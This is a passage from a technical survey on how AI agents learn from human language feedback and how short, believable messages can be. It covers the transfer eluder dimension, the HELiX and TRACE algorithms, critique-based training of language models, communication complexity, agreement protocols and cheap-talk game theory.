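Σᵢ [r(aᵢ) − r′(aᵢ)]² ≤ ε² implies |r(a) − r′(a)| ≤ ε

Otherwise it is ε-independent of them. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each one is ε′-independent of those before it.

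The transfer version replaces the comparison of past rewards with the verifier's loss. For every two hypotheses η and η′,

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓₘᵢₙ(aᵢ)) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here O is the feedback the agent would receive if η′ were true, and ℓₘᵢₙ is the lowest average loss any hypothesis could have on that feedback. If the sum is small, η fits the feedback almost as well as possible even though η′ generated it. The condition then requires the two hypotheses to predict almost the same reward for the next action.

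Random text can't be used to rule out any hypothesis, so its transfer eluder dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from feedback is no harder, by this measure, than learning from the reward, as long as the feedback can be used to tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards for the action just taken. Feedback from a person who says "thanks" whatever the agent does doesn't meet this condition.

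*RetroAgent* (2026) extends the measure to lessons that an agent writes for itself and retrieves from memory.

### A hidden solution of four steps

Suppose a solution has L steps, with S options each. The agent earns 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues calculate how the transfer eluder dimension depends on what the feedback contains. The next table applies their results to four steps with ten options each, which makes 10,000 possible solutions. The last two columns assume that all solutions are equally likely and that the agent searches systematically.

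| Feedback after each attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10, L = 4 | Bits in the first reply | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 10,000 | 0.0015 | 5,000 |
| Place of the first mistake | S × L | 40 | 0.52 | 19 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 4 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 13.3 | 2 |

Suppose a task has four steps with ten options each, which gives 10,000 possible solutions. An agent told only that its attempt is wrong can eliminate one of them. If it is also told that the first mistake is at step 1, it can eliminate all 1,000 solutions that start the same way. With this feedback after every attempt, it can find the right option for each step in turn, with at most nine failures per step. A correction removes this search too, because each failed attempt reveals the right option for at least one more step.

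Each failure loses a reward of 1, so the agent's average regret equals its average number of failures. This is about 5,000 if the agent is told only "right or wrong", and 18 if it is told where the first mistake is. The gap widens quickly for longer solutions. Adding a fifth step multiplies the first figure by about ten but adds only 4.5 to the second.

These savings depend on the agent having enough attempts left to use the feedback. An agent with a single retry learns 3.7 bits from a correction, but its chance of succeeding on the second attempt is only 0.36 percent. Only the full solution helps such an agent much.

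The dimension can also overstate how hard a task is. Suppose the feedback always identifies the best action but reveals nothing about how good the other actions are. The agent can follow this advice and lose no further reward, yet the dimension is infinite because the other actions' rewards stay unknown. (In the table, the full solution does reveal every reward, since all other solutions earn 0.) The measure therefore suits descriptions better than instructions, and Xu and colleagues leave open how to find a measure that gives a lower bound on the difficulty of learning.

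### Three conditions for feedback to teach

The theory assumes that the agent can work out the reward of each action under each hypothesis, and that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. Without the first assumption, an agent could learn from feedback that a parcel contains a barometer and still not know how fast to deliver it. If the agent's reward estimates are off by at most δ, the guaranteed limit on regret rises by an amount proportional to δ in each round.

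The agent must also be able to tell which hypotheses a message contradicts. An accurate correction in a language it can't read is no more useful than random text. The agent only has to judge whether the human's message fits a given hypothesis, which is much easier than predicting what the human will say.

Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that when a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis may fit the resulting feedback better on average. Occasional errors are harmless if they cancel out over many rounds, but consistent errors can keep misleading the agent. Suppose the human counts steps from zero and says "the mistake is at step 1" about the second step. The agent takes this to mean the first step, rules out a correct option, and becomes more confident in a wrong solution with every reply. Xu and colleagues find that a small systematic error of size Δ adds a loss on the order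 of √Δ that continues for as long as the agent keeps acting.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) derives a similar result for a system that learns which language model suits a user. One unit of informative language lowers the upper limit on regret by one unit, and misleading language raises it by at most one. A single misleading remark therefore does limited harm, but a user who misleads the system in every round keeps adding to the regret.

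### HELiX

Xu and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. After an opening move at random, it repeats these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far clearly worse than the best-fitting one.
2. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the action that would earn it.

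In the coin game, the second step would have the agent call tails before it had learned anything about the coin. This step also handles feedback that names the best action, because the agent can stop exploring as soon as the hypotheses agree on what to do. The third step is a standard way to explore. Either the predicted reward is real, or the feedback will usually be evidence against the hypothesis that predicted it.

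Under the three conditions, the regret of HELiX over T rounds is at most on the order of

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can meaningfully distinguish. (The formula leaves out constants and some logarithms.) The average loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero, though slowly: halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss has a more convenient form, such as a squared error, T^(3/4) improves to √T, and halving the average loss takes only four times as many.

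The bound is loose for any particular task. With "right or wrong" feedback on the four-step solution, d is 10,000, so the formula gives at least 100 × T^(3/4). This is more than T, the most an agent could lose, until T reaches 100 million. An agent that tried every solution would lose at most 9,999. However, the bound is guaranteed to hold for every task with a given dimension.

Xu and colleagues tested HELiX by having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out approximate versions of its steps. The model proposed three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, what kind. In Minesweeper, it had 20 moves to uncover the safe squares. HELiX earned more hidden reward in both games than the same model prompted to reason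 its way to one action at a time, and the lead was large in Minesweeper. It also did better than a version without the second step.

HELiX used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as the simpler method, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the true hypothesis was still among the agent's candidates, as the theory requires, at about 96 percent of steps. All the agents read the same feedback, so the games test how well an agent uses messages and don't test whether richer messages teach it faster.

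### Feedback as evidence of a broken rule

In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) varied what the agent could extract from feedback. They treat a rejection as evidence that the agent has violated one of the user's requirements. A user who turns down a film with "I wanted something from the 90s" has ruled out every film from other decades, not just the one offered.

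The TRACE algorithm builds a list of constraints by testing them one at a time. It picks a candidate, such as "released in the 1980s", and offers several films that satisfy both it and every constraint already on the list. If any reply contradicts the list, TRACE drops the candidate. If the candidate survives a fixed number of tests, TRACE adds it to the list and tests another. The possible lists form a tree in which each branch adds one constraint.

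The agent can use a user's reply in two ways. In falsification, it notices only that the reply contradicts the constraints it is testing. In identification, it also extracts the requirement the user named, to test next. If the agent is testing the 1980s, "I wanted something from the 90s" refutes that decade and suggests the right one, while "I wanted a comedy" suggests a genre but is no evidence against the 1980s.

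With falsification alone, the number of candidates TRACE has to test grows with H, the number of possible constraints. With identification, it grows with K/p, where K is the number of constraints the user has and p is the chance that an informative reply reveals one still missing from the list. The second result assumes that the agent never extracts a false constraint and that every wrong candidate rules out all the best options.

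Li and colleagues tested how the content of feedback affects learning speed in a version of Mastermind where the agent has to find the colors of three hidden pegs. A constraint assigns one color to one position, so more colors mean more possible constraints.

| Possible constraints | Tested, falsification only | Success | Tested, with identification | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 | 100% | 3.9 | 100% |
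| 18 | 18.8 | 100% | 4.8 | 100% |
| 30 | 29.4 | 98% | 6.8 | 100% |
| 45 | 45.4 | 88% | 10.5 | 100% |
| 60 | 50.8 | 74% | 18.1 | 99% |

Identification clearly helped, and by more than the theorem guarantees for a game this small. With three true constraints (K = 3), perfect extraction and a 10 percent chance of failure, the theorem guarantees success within 429 tests with identification, compared with 246 for falsification alone when there are 60 possible constraints. Identification has the better guarantee only when there are more than about a hundred possible constraints. However, the number of tests with identification rose more than fourfold as colors were added, although K stayed at 3.

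In a film recommendation task with a simulated user, TRACE with identification succeeded in 73 percent of runs when it could show at most 20 lists of films, and in 86 percent when it could show 60. Methods that only prompted a language model with the same feedback succeeded in at most 42 percent of runs with 20 lists and 48 percent with 60.

Testing a constraint before accepting it protects the agent against its own misreadings. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted constraints with false ones, TRACE's success rate at its default settings fell from 90 to 60 percent, while that of the best method that accepted each constraint immediately fell from 23 to 8 percent. But TRACE still has to detect contradictions, and when a language model did this instead of hand-written rules, the share of falsification-only runs that ever produced an acceptable list fell from 57 to 21 percent.

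A rich message can also help an agent less than a simplified version of it. In a game of twenty questions, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded 12 percent of the time when it read the full replies, 43 percent when it received only the contradictions, and 100 percent when it received the extracted constraints. The full replies contained all of this information, but the model couldn't use it.

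An agent may understand feedback perfectly but plan too poorly to act on it. In a travel planning task, TRACE found all the user's stated requirements for 84 percent of requests with Qwen3-4B and 86 percent with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The final plans passed every check 16 percent of the time with Qwen3-4B and 90 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### What language models learn from critiques

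Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each additional detail in a user's complaint helps a model correct an answer. They took answers to difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a language model insert an error into each. In one example, a command to delete inactive user accounts became a command to delete all user accounts. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. The next table shows how often the models fixed the error.

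| The user's comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| There is an error | 90% | 60% |
| What the error is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

More detailed feedback helped both models, but the full correction improved the weaker model by 32 percentage points and the stronger one, which found most errors without help, by only 9.

Comments from real users also helped, raising the share of resolved complaints from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because the automatic check that produced them agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. The comparison also left out about half of the real comments, which expressed personal wishes, such as for a recipe to be vegan, rather than pointing out faults that would matter to everyone.

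The details of feedback matter more when the agent is stuck. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using rewards alone. The model still failed 29 percent of its training questions on all four attempts. The researchers then gave it one of three kinds of feedback on these questions and asked it to revise its answers. It fixed 7.1 percent of the questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, 6.9 percent when also given the correct final answer, and 55 percent when given a step-by-step critique of its solution.

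The final answer to a problem carries many more bits than the word "incorrect", but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain this using the transfer eluder dimension. For a solution of L steps with S options each, a learner given only the final answer or the word "incorrect" must still search S^L possibilities in the worst case, while a critique that locates the first error reduces the search to S × L.

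They also used the critiques in training, by having the model learn from its revised answers as well as its first attempts. The next table shows the models' average scores without any feedback on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Rewards only (better of two methods) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Rewards and "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
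| Rewards and the final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Rewards and step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Richer feedback produced better models, but the content of the critiques accounts for only part of the gain over rewards alone. When Zhang and colleagues added their changes one by one to the smaller model's training, learning from critique-guided revisions raised the average by 0.6 points. Giving extra weight to correct revisions that the model would rarely have produced by itself added another 3.1. Under the same training method, full critiques beat the feedback "incorrect" by 2.5 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger, which is the fairest measure of the effect of content. The critiques didn't have to come from a stronger model, since Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it wrote its own.

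The gains from more informative feedback can be much larger when success is rare. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get a usable signal from rewards. Each verdict of "right" or "wrong" then carries about 0.01 bits on average, while a critique can be informative after every failed attempt.

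In one set of experiments, a large model criticized the answers of a much smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B. One method had the small model revise its answer after reading the critique, then trained it to give the better answer without the critique. Another trained it to predict what the critique would say. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, the small model solved 6 percent before training. Training on rewards alone raised this to 37 percent, and the two critique-based methods raised it to 80 and 88 percent. On a standard mathematics test, the critique-based methods beat training on rewards alone by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

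Replacing each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct made the revision method less effective. The rest of the training was the same, so this is good evidence that the content of the critiques mattered. But including critiques in the training conversations was not enough to teach a model to answer well without them. A model rewarded for revising its answers in response to critiques learned to use them, but solved only 35 percent of the knights-and-knaves puzzles without help.

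Language models also fail to use some good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that they resist incorporating external corrections, and that changing how they sample answers helped only modestly. The study ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the cause.

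## How short a useful message can be

A step-by-step critique teaches an agent more than the word "incorrect", but it takes longer to write. People have limited time to instruct an agent, so it matters how few bits a message needs to lead to a good decision.

### Naming the action

When the human has all the relevant information, the human can work out the best action and name it. With m actions to choose from, this takes log₂ m bits, rounded up. Suppose the human has made one of 1,000 equally likely observations and the agent has four actions. Reporting the observation takes ten bits and naming the best action takes two, but the agent earns the same reward either way. In the parcel game, naming the speed takes one bit and is worth as much as a four-bit report of the full state.

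Naming actions instead of reporting the observation saves fewer bits as the horizon grows. If five decisions with four options each depend on the same observation, naming all five actions takes ten bits, and the human might as well report the observation.

A short message also has to contain the right bits. Bedaywi and colleagues describe a game in which one player sees a number from 1 to n, and another must decide whether it is on a list that both of them know. One bit is enough if it says whether the number is on the list. But for some lists, a code that sorts the numbers into 2^k groups at random leads to the right decision with an average probability of at most

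½ × (1 + √(2^k / n))

With 1,000 numbers and a random code of five bits, this is only 0.59.

### When the agent knows something too

Suppose a building has an east door and a west door. One leads to the offices and the other to the workshop, but only the agent can see which is which. Only the human knows whether the parcel is for someone in the offices or the workshop. The four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff is 1 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one.

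| | East door leads to the offices | East door leads to the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel is for the offices | East | West |
| Parcel is for the workshop | West | East |

The human can't name the best action here because, as far as the human knows, both doors are equally likely to be right. The agent can't choose the right door by itself either. The one-bit message "It's for the offices" solves the problem, so a description can be more useful than an instruction even when the agent has only one decision to make.

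In other cases, the human needs many more than log₂ m bits. Suppose the human has ordered a parcel numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the agent must decide whether the parcel it is holding is the right one. The agent has only two actions, but if the ordered parcel and the held parcel could have any pair of numbers, the human needs ten bits to guarantee the right decision. With fewer than 1,000 messages, two order numbers would share a message, and an agent holding one of those two parcels couldn't tell whether it was the one the human wanted.

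The length also depends on how the two players' observations are related. If the two numbers never differ by more than one, the human only has to say whether the order number is odd or even. The length depends, too, on how accurate the decision has to be. If all pairs are equally likely, an agent that always answers "wrong parcel" is right 99.9 percent of the time without any message.

### Rectangles of observations

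Bedaywi and colleagues define the communication complexity of a game, CC_α, as the fewest bits the players need to communicate to reach an expected payoff of α. In their model, a third player acts on what the two informed players say. Including this player adds at most log₂ m bits, rounded up, where m is the number of actions, because an informed player who knows the best action can name it.

Imagine a dispatcher who has to choose the door after listening to the human and the agent. Before anyone speaks, all four cells of the table are possible. A bit from the human can rule out a row, and a bit from the agent can rule out a column. Whatever they say, the cells that remain possible form a rectangle, meaning a set of the human's observations combined with a set of the agent's. (The rows and columns in a rectangle need not be next to each other.)

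The partition number, N_α, is the smallest number of rectangles into which someone could divide the table so that a dispatcher told only the right rectangle could earn α. An exchange of k bits can distinguish at most 2^k rectangles, so

N_α ≤ 2^(CC_α)

In the door game, no two cells with the same answer form a rectangle, so a perfect payoff requires four rectangles and therefore two bits. The dispatcher earns 1/2 with no message or with a bit from only one player, and 1 with one bit from each.

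### Finding a short code

Even if a short code exists, it may be hard to find. A human with 1,000 possible observations has 2^1000 ways to assign a one-bit message to each, far too many to search. Bedaywi and colleagues avoid this search by coarsening the game. They list yes-or-no questions about each player's observation and treat observations with the same answers as identical. An action's payoff in the coarsened game is its average payoff over all the cases that the answers don't distinguish.

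An algorithm builds the two lists as follows:

1. Start with no questions, so that each action has a single average payoff.
2. Search for an action and a rectangle for which these averages are badly wrong, giving more weight to likelier rectangles.
3. Add a question about whether the human's observation is in this rectangle's rows, and one about whether the agent's is in its columns. Recalculate the averages.
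4. Repeat until the error is at most ε for every action and rectangle.

Each pair of questions raises the average squared payoff in the coarsened game by at least a fixed amount, and this average cannot exceed its value in the original game. The number of questions is therefore on the order of 1/ε², no matter how many observations are possible.

The players then answer all their questions, and the dispatcher takes the best action given the answers. This earns almost as much as the best short exchange in the original game. That exchange divides the table into only a few rectangles, and the coarsened payoffs are nearly right for each, so it would earn almost as much in the coarsened game. Answering every question does at least as well there, because nothing else affects the coarsened payoffs. The answers earn exactly the same in the original game, because the coarsened payoffs are true averages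 of the original ones.

The result is a theorem. For any achievable payoff α and any tolerance δ, an algorithm can find an exchange that earns at least α − δ, using a number of bits on the order of

N_α × min(m, N_α) / δ²

Its running time is polynomial in 1/δ and in the numbers of observations and actions. The length of the exchange doesn't depend on how many observations the players might have made, but it can grow exponentially with CC_α, since N_α can be as large as 2^(CC_α).

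In practice, the guarantee is weak. With four rectangles and a tolerance of 0.1, even the more favorable version of the proof allows for about 5,000 questions per player. By comparison, a player could report any one of a billion observations in 30 bits. A particular game may need far fewer questions, so the algorithm starts with a rough approximation and refines it only until the payoff is high enough.

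Let CC be the length in bits of the shortest exchange that leads to perfect decisions. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such an exchange that is much shorter than a quarter of 2^CC bits.

The proof uses a version of the parcel-matching game. Each parcel number is a dot, and two dots are connected if the human might have ordered one while the agent holds the other. The human needs a code that gives connected dots different messages. This is the graph coloring problem, with messages as colors. When the numbers differ by at most one, the dots form a row, and "odd" and "even" are the two colors. More complicated graphs are much harder to color: even if 16 colors are enough, it is NP-hard to find a coloring with fewer than 12,870. The human could name one of 16 colors in four bits and the agent could reply in one, but an efficient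 algorithm isn't guaranteed to find any perfect exchange shorter than 14 bits.

This proof depends on the two observations being correlated. For independent observations with one right action per pair, a similar result would disprove the log-rank conjecture, which is well known in communication complexity. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore suspect that proving such a result would be extremely difficult, and they leave open whether the price is lower in this case.

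### Talking until both agree

People usually give an opinion, listen to the other person's and reconsider, rather than answer a prepared list of questions. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior must hold the same current probability if each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities.

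The announcements can be very short. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes a slightly modified version of a method by Scott Aaronson, in which each person says only whether their estimate is lower than, close to or higher than that of an outsider who has heard the conversation so far. The number of bits they need depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know.

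This makes agreement attractive for people working with AI systems. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physician who notices a patient's mood or smell, which is hard to encode for a model. The model, in turn, has learned from more data than the physician could use. They can still exchange predictions. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a model makes a prediction, the human agrees or gives feedback, and the two continue until they agree. Neither has to be a perfect Bayesian, but their predictions must be calibrated, which roughly means that events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

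But agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the door game, the human and the agent both give each door a probability of 1/2, so they agree from the start and would learn nothing by repeating their estimates to each other. Frongillo and colleagues use a game with the same structure to show that two people can agree on an estimate that is far from the one they would reach if they shared everything they know.

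Bedaywi and colleagues measure how much payoff players can lose when they announce what they think is the best action. Suppose each of two players sees only their own random digit, and the right action is to name the last digit of the two digits' sum. A right answer earns 0.99, or 1 if the answer is 0. Each player considers all ten answers equally likely, so both announce 0 because a correct 0 earns slightly more. They agree immediately, never change their minds, and earn 0.1 on average. If one player had told the other their digit, they would have earned about 0.99 on average.

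With two players, the loss can't be much worse than this. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that if payoffs are never negative and further announcements can't change anyone's mind, the players earn at least α/√N_α, or a tenth of what they could have earned when there are 100 rectangles. The guarantee gets weaker when more players share the information.

The first agreement may also not last. Suppose again that the parcel numbers differ by at most one, and that each matching pair is 1.5 times as likely as each pair of neighbors. A player with the lowest or highest number puts the chance of a match at 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, and announces "same". A player with any other number puts it at 1.5/3.5, or 43 percent, and announces "different". Two players with numbers in the middle of the range agree on "different" in the first round, though they are often wrong. They learn from the announcements only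 that neither has a number at the end of the range. If they continue, each round rules out one more number at each end. With 1,000 numbers, their opinions take about 250 rounds on average to settle. They could have found out whether their numbers matched in one round if each had said "odd" or "even".

Frongillo and colleagues give a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. The players' information must be substitutes, meaning that learning what one player knows is less useful to someone who already knows what the other knows. This must hold within every rectangle a conversation might reach. The door game violates the condition because each player's fact is useless without the other's.

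Collina and colleagues use a weaker condition. Whenever the players' pooled information could improve on the best constant prediction, at least one player's own information must also improve on it, if only slightly. Linear prediction rules meet this condition. For example, if a patient's risk is the sum of one score based on the physician's observations and another based on the model's inputs, the physician and the model can pool their evidence by exchanging predictions. They can't do this when one fact reverses the meaning of the other, as in the door game.

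Bedaywi and colleagues show that a short exchange exists whenever the condition of Collina and colleagues holds. Suppose there are four actions, and one player's information can always raise the expected payoff by at least 0.1 until it reaches 0.9. Then nine rounds are enough, and since both players name an action in each round, they send at most 36 bits. A short exchange can also exist when the condition fails, as in the door game, which needs only two bits. The coarsening method therefore works in more games than exchanging opinions does, but it requires a complete table of observations, probabilities and payoffs. The method of Collina and colleagues works without a known prior, and each side can learn from its own data.

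### Deciding what to share at every step

In longer tasks, an action can change what the players see next, and they can choose at each step what to tell each other. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies such teams. At each step, the players make private observations, choose which parts of their past observations and actions to share, and then act. They try to maximize their total reward minus the total penalty for sharing.

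Finding the best plan is intractable in general. If the players share nothing, the problem is NEXP-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time solution. If they share everything, the team acts as a single planner that can't see the full state of the world, and the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time solution is very unlikely. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that a model in which players can communicate only some of the time is equivalent to one in which they can always communicate but incur a penalty for doing so. Both models lie between these extremes.

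Liu and colleagues look for conditions that make planning easier. The main ones are:

- The players' combined observations must be informative enough to tell different beliefs about the state apart.
- If one player's action affects another player, the second must know what the first knew when acting, even without any optional messages.
- Players must decide what kind of information to share using only what everyone already knows.

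Under these conditions and some more technical ones, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time for several common patterns of sharing. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for several of these conditions, dropping just one can make the problem intractable again.

The condition that players can't base the decision to share on private information fits human instructions poorly. It would let a human report a parcel's state at every third step, but not speak up only when something looks wrong. In the second case, the human's silence is also a message that the agent has to interpret. Liu and colleagues prove that planning is NP-hard without this condition.

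The algorithms were tested on two small standard problems. In one, two players must avoid opening a door with a tiger behind it. In the other, two robots try to meet on a three-by-three grid. The players always learned each other's information one step late, but could share it sooner in exchange for a deduction from their payoff. The next table shows the average payoff over ten steps, after these deductions.

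| Cost of each item shared | Tiger | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| No extra sharing | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Free, everything shared | 3.87 | 0.15 |

Smaller penalties for sending messages led to higher payoffs in both tasks. On the grid, the total penalties imply that the players shared nothing at the highest penalty per item, about four items at the middle one and about 22 at the lowest. The grid result without a penalty is odd, because a team that plans perfectly can't do worse with more information. The learning algorithm must have failed to find a good plan with so much information to consider. With only four steps, sharing without a penalty gave the best result.

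*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) makes planning easier for teams that share everything. Its result requires only that someone who sees the latest observation could guess the hidden state correctly with at least some fixed probability ρ, whatever the state is. For example, if each observation could come from at most three states, a random guess among them gives ρ = 1/3.

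The planner can't observe which guesses were right, but if ρ is 1/2, there is a better than 99 percent chance that at least one of the last seven was. Given the time of the latest right guess, the planner could ignore everything earlier and work out its current belief from the actions and observations since then. Because that time is unknown, the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time, which takes far less memory than storing the whole history. For any fixed ρ, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time. Dobson and colleagues show that their condition is weaker than the one Liu and colleagues place on observations, and that a computer can check it in polynomial time. However, their result doesn't cover a team that still has to decide what to share.

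Designers can also give up on finding the best plan. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), agents searching for survivors compare the immediate value of each message with the resources needed to send it, much as Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's robots did. In this task, an English status report takes about 1,480 bits, an agent's raw data takes 218, and naming the map cell where an agent is heading or has found a survivor takes 18.

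## When shared interests make messages believable

A human who knows the right speed for a parcel can tell the agent in one bit, but this helps only if the agent believes it. Words like "sturdy" and "fragile" are cheap talk, which means that saying them carries no penalty and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. A listener who believes a lie makes a mistake, and if the mistake also hurts the speaker, the speaker has no reason to lie. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two opposite views among economists. Some doubt that anyone would tell the truth when lying carries no penalty, while others assume that people who can talk will reach an efficient outcome.

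### How far interests have to agree

If the human in the parcel game earns a private bonus of 20 for every fast delivery, on top of the shared payoff, the human still prefers a fragile parcel to be delivered slowly, for a payoff of 4, than quickly, for −60 + 20 = −40. Truthful reports remain in the human's interest until the bonus exceeds 64. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general rule that full honesty can be an equilibrium whenever both players rank the actions in the same order in every state, even if their payoffs differ.

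With a bonus of 70, the human wants every parcel delivered quickly and would call all of them sturdy. The agent then learns nothing from the word, so it delivers slowly. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk can be informative only if senders with different information want different actions. The human loses too. The human would earn 72.4 on average, bonuses included, if the agent could rely on truthful reports, but earns 4 when the agent ignores the reports.

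### Babbling under a common payoff

Even without a bonus, the agent may have no reason to listen. Suppose the human flips a coin to decide whether to say "sturdy" or "fragile", and the agent delivers slowly no matter what it hears. The human can't gain by telling the truth, because the agent ignores the message, and the agent can't gain by listening, because the message is random. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. In an informative equilibrium, the messages depend on the state. If the human tells the truth and the agent acts on it, they earn 9.4 instead of 4, and neither can gain by changing alone.

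*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this to programs that learn to communicate by trial and error. If training ends with the programs ignoring their communication channel, they have reached an equilibrium of their game, and a larger channel won't help.

Farrell and Rabin call babbling "absurd" when two people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But an informative equilibrium can also be implausible. In another of their examples, a worker knows which of two jobs needs doing, and the firm can hire her for either job or as a manager who chooses between them.

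| | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hired for the right job | 2 | 5 |
| Hired for the wrong job | 1 | −2 |
| Hired as manager | 3 | 3 |

In one equilibrium, the worker reveals which job is the right one. This equilibrium holds only if the firm interprets everything she might say, including "I'd rather not tell you", as naming one of the jobs. If the firm would take those words as a refusal to answer, she will say them, and the firm will make her a manager.

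### How much a biased human can say

Between full agreement and open conflict, some information can still get through. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. In the standard example of their model, the agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1. The best speed for the agent, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the human knows it. The two players' losses are

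agent: (a − θ)²  human: (a − θ − b)²

The number b is the human's bias, which both players know. With a bias of 0.1, the human always wants the agent to go 0.1 faster than the agent would choose with the same information.

Exact reports aren't believable when the human has this incentive to exaggerate. If the agent took the human's numbers at face value, the human would add 0.1 to each. If the agent subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the human would add 0.2. Vague messages can avoid the problem because the only exaggeration available may be too large to benefit the human.

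Suppose the human says "slow" when θ is below 0.3 and "fast" when it is above. The agent's best response to each word is the average of the speeds that word covers, 0.15 for "slow" and 0.65 for "fast". When θ is exactly 0.3, the human wants a speed of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both responses, so either word gives a loss of 0.0625. When θ is lower, the human prefers the agent's response to "slow", and when it is higher, the response to "fast". The human never gains by using the wrong word, so this is an equilibrium.

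Without a message, the agent would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.083, on average. With the two words, it loses (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. Full information would reduce the loss to 0, so the two words provide 63 percent of the possible gain.

The same reasoning applies to longer vocabularies. At each boundary, the human must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The next table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

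| Bias | Messages | Boundaries | Average bits | Agent's average loss | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 2.6 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 1.4 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 | 0.083 | 0% |

Requests for low speeds are more precise than requests for high ones. A human who wants to push the speed up is believable when asking for a low speed, but a request for a high speed has to be vague enough that people with slightly slower parcels won't make the same request.

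Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of payoffs and priors. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof without changing the theorem.

Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, including babbling. With squared losses, the human's average loss is always the agent's plus b², so both prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting that equilibrium. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and θ is 0. Under babbling, the agent goes at 0.5 and the human loses 0.16. The human would lose only 0.01 by convincing the agent of the truth, and the agent can easily believe "this one should go as slowly as possible" from someone who wants speed. With two messages, the agent goes at 0.15 and the human loses 0.0025, so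 the human no longer gains by convincing the agent that θ is 0.

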